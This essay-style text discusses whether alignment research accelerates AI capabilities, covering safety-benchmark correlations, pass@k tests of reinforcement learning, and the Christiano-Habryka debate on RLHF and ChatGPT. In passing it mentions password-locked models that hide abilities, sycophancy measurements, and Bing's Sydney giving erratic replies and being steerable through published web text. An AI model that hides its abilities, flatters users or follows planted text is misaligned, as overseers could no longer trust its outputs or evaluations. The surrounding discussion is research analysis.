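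They ask researchers to at least improve the balance between safety and capability. In image recognition, for example, more accurate models also tend to be better at noticing unusual pictures. Suppose models with 80% accuracy usually notice 70% of unusual pictures, and models with 85% accuracy notice 75%. A method that raises detection from 70% to 75% while leaving accuracy at 80% has improved the balance. If accuracy also rises to 85%, the balance hasn't improved, because models that accurate usually notice 75% anyway. The stricter standard they suggest for more cautious researchers is almost no capability gain as a side effect.

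Their checklist has 15 questions, which authors answer in an appendix to their paper. Most of the first eight concern how the work might reduce catastrophic risk. Six more concern capabilities. Two of these need written answers, on how the work improves safety more than capabilities and on how it could speed up capabilities or catastrophe. The other four are boxes to tick:

- Does the work make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
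- Does it help with general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the ability in question?
- Does the work improve safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of them?

RLHF would get a tick for the second question, and so would nearly every project that meets Cotra's criteria.

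One of the completed checklists, for a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally, includes a contribution to general capabilities that no test of the agents would have revealed, because the gain was in the software. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had modified a popular software library so that it generated text from GPT-2 more efficiently.

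Two other completed checklists show how much the answers depend on who fills them in. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studied RLHF with several simulated teachers, each reliable on different parts of a task. They trained toy agents that balanced a pole or walked. Sending each question to the most expert teacher raised the walker's average reward from 259 to 890. Such an agent has no commercial value, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote at length about possible harm. The paper says that learning from human feedback had already produced large gains in language models, and that better versions might produce more. They might also let people with less expertise train AI systems for harmful purposes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman expected the work to do more good than harm, mainly because it could help AI with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, but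 they said they were unsure.

The other checklist came from a team that worked on real language models. The team found patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and used them to change the model's output. In the checklist, the team wrote that the underlying model was fixed and only nudged, so the work did not broadly improve general capabilities. The only harm it described was that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI. But the team had also used its method to pick out correct answers on standard question-answering tests, and one version of the method trained small add-on weights. A developer could use either to get better answers from a model.

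Daniels-Koch and Freedman, who trained toy agents, reported a greater risk of capability gains than the team that worked on language models, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Daniels-Koch and Freedman considered what other people might do with better RLHF, while the other team considered what had happened to its own model. Both answers are defensible, but comparing them reveals little about which project adds more capability.

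Authors also have an interest in the answer, since a favourable one may help them get a grant. Some answers are too general to test. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) trained no model and proposed a way to think about the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. They argued that their framework favours safety because it encourages people to consider safety before improving capabilities, which may be true but has no measurement to support it.

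The checklist takes little time and may reveal something like the faster library. As well as completing it, Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure how a method affects both the safety score and a standard indicator of general capability.

### Correlation with capability across models

If a safety test mostly measures capability, a model's score can rise because the model became more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for tests of this kind. Its title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

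They began with a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they found the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is its value on that sum. Among 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. They then compared the models' ranking by capability score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

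Here is a made-up example with five models and only two capability benchmarks, mathematics and reading. The two benchmarks get equal weights of about 0.71. Model A is 1.15 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 1.32 below in reading, so its capability score is 0.71 × (−1.15 − 1.32), or about −1.74.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to flattery |
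|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.74 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 55 | −0.89 | 42 | 62 |
| C | 30 | 65 | −0.54 | 38 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 1.47 | 55 | 45 |
| E | 90 | 75 | 1.71 | 61 | 50 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

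From lowest to highest capability score, the models rank A, B, C, D, E. The truthfulness ranking is the same except that B and C swap places. Those two models each differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For resistance to flattery, the squared differences add up to 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. In this example, more capable models tend to be more truthful but also flatter their users more.

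The next table gives some of Ren and colleagues' results for chat models. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench (a language model rates conversations) | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena (users choose between two answers) | 62.1% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
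| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge | Biology | −87.5% |
| | Chemistry | −81.1% |
| | Cybersecurity | −86.0% |
| Resistance to flattery | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

For calibration, the correlation is with accuracy on one broad knowledge test instead of the capability score. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA correlates with general capability about as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low, and say that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability.

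They also argue that nobody can reliably guess whether scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability. One social bias benchmark has a part with ambiguous questions and a part whose questions supply the missing information. Scores on the ambiguous part had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and scores on the other part had a correlation of 76.8%. The benchmark's creators had presented the second part as a test of ordinary question answering, but AI companies still reported it as a measure of safety.

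The negative figures for hazardous knowledge mean that more capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to pass off a capability gain as progress on such a test. But a researcher could raise the score by damaging the model's knowledge in general, so she also needs to check what the model can still do.

### Why the correlation does not settle the case of one method

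A correlation across models describes the benchmark and doesn't show whether a particular method adds capability. Suppose the researcher trains model C in the example to be honest, and its truthfulness score rises from 38 to 50 while its mathematics and reading scores stay the same. Her method has added no capability that these tests can detect. But the correlation between truthfulness and capability rises from 0.9 to 1, because model C now ranks third on both lists.

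People's preferences among chat models largely follow capability, but labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was much larger and more capable.

The two measures of calibration in the table show the same thing in arithmetic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. (The table reverses the sign.) If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. This is the sum of two parts:

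(0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.09 + 0.24

The Brier score has two parts. The first measures bad calibration, and the second depends only on accuracy if the model states the same confidence every time. Two such models that are perfectly calibrated, with 60% and 90% accuracy, score 0.24 and 0.09. Ranking different models by Brier score is therefore close to ranking them by accuracy. But if a model with 60% accuracy always states 90% confidence, training it to state 60% instead improves its score from 0.33 to 0.24 without giving it any more right answers. Ren and colleagues accept that the score can isolate calibration when comparing methods on one model, but warn against using it to compare different models.

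Their criticism of scalable oversight has a similar weakness. Scores on two data sets often used in this research, one of graduate-level science questions and one of questions about long texts, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. From this they conclude that much of the research tends to repackage capability work. But in sandwiching experiments, the questions only supply a task that non-experts can't judge unaided. The experiment measures how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the method closes, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily close more of it. The criticism does apply to a paper that reports only higher accuracy on the questions.

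The correlations also describe only models that existed in 2024, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness tests may have measured something distinct from general capability in earlier models, even though scores on them now follow it, and they recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. For a researcher who plans to use TruthfulQA, a high correlation doesn't prove that her method adds capability, but it still means that a higher score alone is poor evidence of honesty.

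### The same model with and without the method

The researcher can find out what her own method does by testing a model before and after training, on the safety test and on several tests of general ability. She also needs a control, because almost any further training can change a model's scores. She could make two copies of the original model and give both the same amount of extra training, on the same questions where possible, but use the honesty method on only one.

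Suppose the original model gets 60% on a test of general knowledge, the honest copy gets 64% and the control gets 63%. Without the control, she would attribute all 4 points of the gain to honesty training, when she can attribute only 1. Even that point may be luck, because with 500 questions the difference between two independent scores in this range has a standard error of about 3 points. She would need roughly 18,000 questions for a 1-point difference to be twice its standard error, or fewer if she compares the copies question by question.

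A fair comparison of two training methods matches the amount of computation as well as the number of training steps. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a variant of reinforcement learning called DAPO solved 26.5% of unseen mathematics problems on one attempt, compared with 25.1% for a more ordinary method. But DAPO needs roughly three to six times as many samples in each training step. Running the ordinary method for 300 steps instead of 150 raised its score to 27.1%, so extra computation could explain DAPO's whole advantage.

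The researcher should also let the control use as much computation on each question as the honest model does. Otherwise, if the honest model writes a draft and criticises it before answering, she may credit her method with a gain that comes from the extra computation.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. InstructGPT's large loss on one reading test nearly disappeared when the prompt included examples, so she should test both copies with an ordinary question and with a good prompt. The tests also need room for improvement, since a model that already scores 98% can hardly show a gain.

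*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the method that looks better can depend on the number of attempts allowed. The paper compares two copies of a 7-billion-weight model trained on the same mathematics data, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO. On the Minerva test, the reinforcement learning copy solved more problems in one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned copy solved more within 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). A researcher who measured only single attempts would have concluded that reinforcement learning added more capability.

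Ren and colleagues have a different concern, that researchers stop making this kind of comparison. Early research on recognising blurred or noisy images proposed scores that controlled for a model's general accuracy. Later papers drifted towards scores that did not, so researchers could improve their results by using a better model. Ren and colleagues expect the same pressure on any popular safety benchmark that correlates with capability, and they prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a controlled comparison is still just as informative about the method being tested.

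The comparison covers only the abilities she tested, on a model of one size. In Anthropic's early experiments with RLHF, it would have given opposite results for small and large models. A method that leaves her model's abilities unchanged may also still help someone else train a stronger model.

### Many attempts at the same problem

If the honest copy does get better at something, the researcher will want to know whether the ability is new or the original model already had it. When she can check the answers, she can let both copies try each problem many times and compare how often each solves it within one attempt and within, say, fifty.

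She could make exactly fifty attempts and see whether any succeeds, but for a hard problem the result would depend heavily on luck. A steadier method is to make more attempts than she needs, count the successes, and work out how often a random batch of fifty would contain at least one. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimate for *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of batches that contain only failures.

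Take the model that solves an algebra problem in 5 of 100 attempts. For *k* = 1, the estimate is 1 − 95/100 = 5%. For *k* = 50, a batch contains no success only if all five successful attempts are among the fifty left out. The chance of that is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) ≈ 0.028

so the estimate is about 97%. If training raises the model's successes to 60 in 100, its single-attempt rate rises by 55 points but its fifty-attempt rate rises by only 3. Training has made an existing ability reliable without extending what the model can do.

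Averages over many problems can hide a different result. In the following made-up test, each model makes 100 attempts at each of three problems.

| Problem | Successes before | Successes after | Within 50 attempts, before | Within 50 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5 | 60 | 97% | 100% |
| Geometry | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Probability | 5 | 0 | 97% | 0% |
| Average | 3.3 | 26.7 | 65% | 67% |

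The model has learned to solve geometry problems but can no longer solve probability problems, so its average success rate within fifty attempts hardly changes. That average alone would suggest that training only made existing abilities more reliable. Wu and colleagues therefore match the results problem by problem. In one of their comparisons, two models each solved 12 language questions but had only 10 in common.

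Success within many attempts is an imperfect measure of latent ability because guessing can inflate it. A model that answers a four-option multiple-choice question at random is almost certain to be right at least once in fifty attempts, so the method is useless for such questions. It works best for programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

A model can also have an ability and still fail every attempt to use it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, for example, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often revealed more than extra attempts would have. If the honest copy succeeds where the original never does, the researcher should fine-tune the original on a few demonstrations before she concludes that her method created a new ability.

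### Does reinforcement learning take a model beyond its base?

This test is central to a dispute about how developers train reasoning models. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, alignment researchers who use it have less reason to fear that they are creating dangerous ones.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing reinforcement learning methods do not give a model abilities that its base model lacks. On unseen mathematics problems, 450 steps of training raised a 7-billion-weight model's success on one attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its success within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a contest of 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Results on programming problems were similar, which makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation. Among the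 programming problems they listed, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had not.

They also tested whether the trained model was just repeating itself. Raising the randomness of its output to match the base model's helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. They suggested that reinforcement learning might do better with more exploration or more interaction with an environment.

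The ProRL paper argues that the limit applies mainly to subjects in which the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. Its method trains for much longer than usual, penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, and resets that copy from time to time so that the model can keep exploring.

Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models with 1.5 billion weights, using up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Their team included people at Nvidia, the company that developed ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They found three different outcomes:

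- On a hard puzzle about colouring a network, ProRL raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%. Within 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle, so the ability was already there.
- On three other kinds of puzzle, one ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts they made. This looks like a real extension.
- On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL did better on one attempt, 28% against 4%. Within 1,024 attempts, it solved 30% of the problems and the starting model solved 40%.

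Across about 3,400 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives ProRL's defenders some support, but the model also lost 113 questions there. Six other models trained with reinforcement learning also lost more questions than they gained, though both numbers were small for the larger models.

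These counts may overstate the losses, because Wu and colleagues mostly checked final answers, and a model that gives varied answers has more chances to hit the right number by accident in thousands of attempts. The counts may also overstate the gains, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700.

Research in 2026 has not produced a single answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model produces answers it could already give. It argues that a model needs a larger share of correct solutions to draw on if it is to solve more problems within many attempts, and that ordinary training can use or lose what the base model has but doesn't add to it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of models that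 do arithmetic and concluded that training had changed their final outputs but not how they represented reasoning errors.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result decisive, but its evidence is much too weak for that. In its experiment, which cost about three dollars, a 14-billion-weight model's score rose 2.1 points with one attempt per problem, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole loss may be a single problem.

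By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested a model throughout training on problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A noticeable share became solvable, including on a test that differed from the training problems. As training went on, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Training only on the hardest problems raised the rate of success within 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests.

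*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a possible reason for the conflicting results. When a model had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but not more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pre-trained model, both measures improved, with up to 32 attempts allowed. They suggest that a model that has seen the solutions only refines them, while one that hasn't must discover its own. But 32 attempts is a low limit, and some of the gain over many attempts might disappear if the models were allowed thousands.

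There is now evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it lacked before, but most of the measured improvement still comes from making existing abilities more reliable. The new abilities a model gains are often outweighed by the abilities it loses in the same training. The result also depends on what the model learned beforehand and which problems it trains on. Cai and colleagues, for example, argue that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do when the training follows a curriculum.

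A researcher who uses reinforcement learning for alignment therefore can't assume that she is only drawing out abilities the model already has. She can run the test on her own model, but only for tasks with answers she can check. For medical advice or honesty about a model's plans, nobody can automatically pick out the good answers among 256 attempts. The test also doesn't show whether a gain matters. If training raised a model's success rate at breaking into a computer from 1% to 60%, the model would be much more dangerous, even though the ability was not new.

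## Estimating how far a project speeds up AI development

Suppose the researcher's honesty method also makes models a little better at answering questions. The harm depends mostly on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result. Nobody can measure that, because we can't observe what would have happened if she had done something else. Several people have still guessed at numbers, and their guesses show which assumptions matter most.

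### The side effect as a share of the benefit

Cotra's projects would show people that models can do more than they thought, which might attract money to AI. She estimated that a dollar of such research would have to draw in about $100 of other investment to speed up AI development by the same proportion as alignment research. The figure is so high because AI development gets much more money. For example, if this kind of alignment research had a budget of $10 million a year and AI development had $1 billion, another $1 million would raise the alignment budget by 10%, but it would have to attract $100 million to raise the development budget by 10%.

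Few projects are likely to attract that much. But that figure is right only if a 10% increase in development does as much harm as a 10% increase in alignment research does good. If the increase in development does ten times as much harm, attracting $10 per dollar is enough to cancel the project's benefit.

Christiano made a similar estimate by multiplying three numbers:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% to 10%, depending on whom one counts.
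- *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effect when choosing projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10, on the assumption that safety research is a tenth of everything people are usefully doing to prepare for advanced AI.

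The harm of the side effect, as a share of the benefit, is then

*A* × *B* × *C*

With *A* at 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. A year of safety research brings advanced AI forward by 1% of a year, or about four days. Each day of speedup does ten times as much harm as a day of safety research does good, so the speedup cancels a little over a month of the year's work. With *A* at 1%, it cancels about four days.

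Christiano's own estimate was near the low end, because he thought capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and the training of new people. He also thought safety researchers would lose a lot by avoiding whole topics, because they would give up the best work in those topics. Cutting every topic a little would remove only the least promising work in each.

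Christiano's *B* is an average, so it is a poor guide to an unusual project. If a project speeds up capabilities as much as direct work on them would, *B* is 100%, and with *A* at 10% the side effect cancels the benefit. Developing a more efficient way to run reinforcement learning could be such a project. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case can overturn the general estimate.

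### RLHF and the $10 billion

The case people argue about most is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. In a footnote he added afterwards, he made what he called wild guesses about his effect on AI progress. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

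Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited at least half of this to RLHF, because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

At first Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable, but part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including much of what large technology companies spent internally. $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that total, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if investment rose for only one year. Overall, he thought the release of ChatGPT had brought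 advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, since more of it would go to companies trying to build general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

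| Assumption | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| What RLHF added to ChatGPT | Little beyond what training on good example dialogues would have given | At least half of its effect on investment |
| What would have happened otherwise | Someone would soon have done the same, and GPT-4 would have shown people how good the models were | Few others were trying, so the delay could have been long |
| What the new money pays for | Much the same as other AI investment | More direct attempts to build general AI, which are three to five times as harmful |
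| Race effects | Possibly more important than the weeks lost | More companies competing, and regulation harder to pass |
| Time lost through the release | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

These inputs are all uncertain. One reader doubted that the largest companies could spend so much so quickly, and suggested they would spend about $50 billion in total. In that case, either the $10 billion added by ChatGPT would be a much larger share of the total, or ChatGPT added less than that. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

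The estimates in weeks are for the whole release. If RLHF accounted for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, the technique sped up AI development by 4 to 8 weeks, and responsibility for that would be shared between its inventors and the people who turned it into a product. Christiano's "few days" for his own work is therefore further from Habryka's view than the table suggests, but the gap is smaller than comparing days with months would imply.

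### What would have happened anyway

Christiano thought that if he hadn't worked on RLHF, someone else would have. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, turned to language models after GPT-3 and wanted to make useful things. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would remove a commercial obstacle. The best evidence that the work was inevitable would have been an RLHF team with no ties to alignment researchers, but Habryka knew of none. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its members came from OpenAI.

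Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI during this period, and his 2026 history *What just happened?* supports Habryka on this point. Schulman's WebGPT team had already built a question-and-answer format and trained it with RLHF. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it left out the unreliable browsing. After moving from OpenAI's safety effort to DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped start work on large language models there and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic built its first assistant as alignment research. So when people at these companies said that somebody else would do it anyway, they were partly talking about other people who worried about alignment.

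This weakens the argument from replaceability but doesn't refute it. Companies without such people might have found RLHF later, or used a cruder method. Anthropic's decision not to release its assistant before ChatGPT also shows that a company with a working chatbot didn't have to start a race.

Habryka also recalled that, over the previous two years, people had defended their work on RLHF to him by saying that it probably wouldn't happen without them, and that it would do little harm because RLHF was not what held back commercial products. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF sooner or later. Whichever view a researcher takes applies to the benefits of her work as well as the harms. If others would have developed her method two years later, her work brings both forward by two years. If they would have developed it a month later, she deserves little credit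 or blame.

### What Sydney showed about RLHF

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became known for aggressive and erratic replies. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without using RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence against Christiano's view, arguing that if Sydney was what a company got from the next best method, then RLHF had made the difference in whether people could use the product.

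Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot and earlier OpenAI and Google models without RLHF did not. Habryka found poor data a plausible explanation, but doubted it enough to suggest a bet. Sydney could also search the web, so users could steer it by publishing text for it to find. *What just happened?* treats the absence of RLHF as a fact, though it was a guess in the original argument. Even if the guess was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in too many other ways for a comparison to show what RLHF alone had added.

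One commenter suggested that both sides could be partly right. RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but prevent many of its bad ones. Ordinary comparisons between models would then show a small difference, as Christiano said they did, while a company worried about embarrassing answers would notice a large one. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, agreed with Habryka after Sparrow. *What just happened?* quotes him as saying that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

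Ngo also cites the InstructGPT result in which people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model over a hundred times larger. He says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI reported that result for the original GPT-3, which had none. Christiano's point was about how much RLHF adds to training on good examples, and this comparison doesn't measure that. Ngo later accepted that the hundredfold figure might shrink a lot, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its labellers. But labellers who had no part in the training preferred the small model about as often.

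### What a lost week costs

People sometimes argue that even a tiny gain in capability does great harm if it comes early, because later progress builds on it. Whether this is true depends on how capability grows. If it doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% brings every later milestone forward by log₂ 1.1 years, or about 50 days, whether the gain comes now or in five years.

Early gains save more time if the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose capability is inversely proportional to the time left until some milestone. A 10% gain then divides the time left by 1.1, which saves about eleven months if ten years are left but only about two months if two years are left. AI systems that help build their successors could produce this kind of growth.

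Nate Soares gives a reason why even a small loss of time could be fatal. In his toy model, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four lines of work that take 25 years each, and extra people don't make them go faster. The alignment methods are ready after

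max(time for parallel work, time for serial work)

which here is 25 years if enough people join in. Suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI forward by two years. Dangerous AI now arrives after 24 years, one year before the serial work is done. The project did far more for alignment than for capabilities, and it still turned success into failure.

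In an earlier example, a project that brought alignment methods forward by a month and dangerous AI forward by a day widened the margin by 29 days. That holds only if the project shortens whichever alignment work will finish last. In Soares's model, more parallel work doesn't help once the serial work is the bottleneck, so a project that saves only a month of parallel work would narrow the margin by a day.

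The model's result changes if the margin isn't narrow. If dangerous AI is 40 years away, losing two years still leaves plenty of time. If it is ten years away, the serial work will be late with or without the project. Nobody knows which case applies, so it is best to treat the loss as a change in the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 20-year period, and that the serial work will finish at some point in that period. Each week of acceleration then raises the chance of finishing too late by about 0.1 percentage points. Christiano's estimate of how far the release of ChatGPT sped up AI would mean an increase of 0.1 to 0.4 points, and Habryka's would mean 0.8 to 1.5 points. An increase of 1.5 points is a lot for a single product, but a project that speeds up AI by an hour would add less than a thousandth of a point.

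Soares expects research that needs new concepts for thinking about minds to be mostly serial, and observations of how current models behave to be mostly parallel. His view is a strong argument against alignment work on real models. Christiano disagrees about the value of the early years, because he thinks most of the safety community's present work is at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, when researchers can study AI systems that show the dangerous behaviour. If he is right, the most useful research can't start until those systems exist, and an extra year now matters less than an extra year then.

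### The overhang argument

The argument from overhang is based on this difference in value. Overhang is unused potential for progress that people could later realise quickly. Christiano argued that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have grown more slowly at first, then much faster once they found out how good the models were. He would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a developer that has spent less can scale up faster afterwards.

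He gave an example with numbers. Suppose something makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. This might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because chips and training budgets, for example, still take time to grow. People lose a year of the early period but gain half a year of the later one. If time in the later period is worth twice as much, they break even:

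−1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

On this reasoning, Christiano thought the world might have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. But he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time GPT-3 appeared. So in his view, overhang makes acceleration today less harmful but not good.

A researcher who had joined OpenAI argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if two conditions hold. Someone must be almost certain to close it anyway, and closing it early must not lead to further progress, for example by attracting money or giving people longer to build on the new ability. Almost everyone would agree that releasing ChatGPT failed the second condition.

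Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, may be an example of an overhang that people left alone. Critics of Christiano's argument said that a small group of players of the text game AI Dungeon had known about the technique for a few years before it spread, and that this delay had drastically slowed progress. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, because the technique caught on at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it. An alignment researcher who had urged EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the technique later said it was unclear whether keeping quiet had made any difference.

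In *What just happened?*, Ngo rejects most arguments from overhang. He starts from the simple view that progress takes time, so people who start earlier get further. An overhang argument only works if something else will limit progress later. He says that people in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public awareness and more, each time assuming that something else would remain scarce. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a possible overhang of computing power. Ngo lost trust in this argument when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

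Computing power was the most plausible remaining limit, but investors have put a lot of money into that too. *What just happened?* reports that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo adds that many people in AI safety now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly through software alone. If that idea is right, a shortage of chips would not slow progress when it mattered most.

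One commenter defended the argument. He wrote that progress would be slower at any given level of capability because people would reach that level with fewer chips, though nobody denied that faster work now brings dangerous AI sooner. He thought this would be true even if AI improved itself through software alone, since it would have fewer chips to run on. He conceded that impressive AI might also draw more money into chips, which would undermine the argument. Another commenter thought that AI would probably improve itself fastest when hardware was also growing fastest, and that the attempts to use up the overhang had come at about the worst possible time.

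The defence is sound within limits, but it applies much better to a little-noticed software improvement than to a popular product. A researcher who publishes a slightly better training method may use up some potential without changing how many chips the world builds. ChatGPT probably used up some potential and also changed how many chips the world builds.

### Ngo's charge, and some answers

In *What just happened?*, Ngo criticizes how people reasoned, but he does not claim to know that this acceleration was bad on balance. He argues that people who wanted money, prestige or influence had a motive to stop thinking once they had imagined a future in which their project helped. He compares them to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but makes it bigger by investing anyway, expecting to sell just before it bursts.

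Some of the people he criticises have at least partly answered him. In 2023, Christiano agreed there was a serious case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models, but thought RLHF was not the main problem. He also told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Irving, who later left DeepMind to work on AI safety for the British government, wrote that technical safety work inside AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

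Sam Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight at Anthropic, replied to *What just happened?* He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and would change course if they had turned out badly. But he did not think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo had counted the harms and assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Marks thought things could be much worse, with AI systems that caused far more havoc, thought in ways nobody could read, or were good at making money but useless for investigating their own behaviour. He did agree that the arguments about overhang looked weak in hindsight.

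Ngo answered that a full accounting would require comparing the real world with imaginary ones, which he thinks nobody can do reliably. Another commenter objected that the people Ngo criticises had mostly accepted that acceleration was bad but argued that other benefits outweighed it. The commenter said Ngo would have to weigh those benefits too in order to show that these people reasoned badly by their own standards.

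Evidence of motivated reasoning is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but it does not provide a better one. Ngo's own inferences about motives can also be wrong. He criticised Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back an influential OpenAI paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew the criticism after commenters reported that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei may have opposed publishing it.

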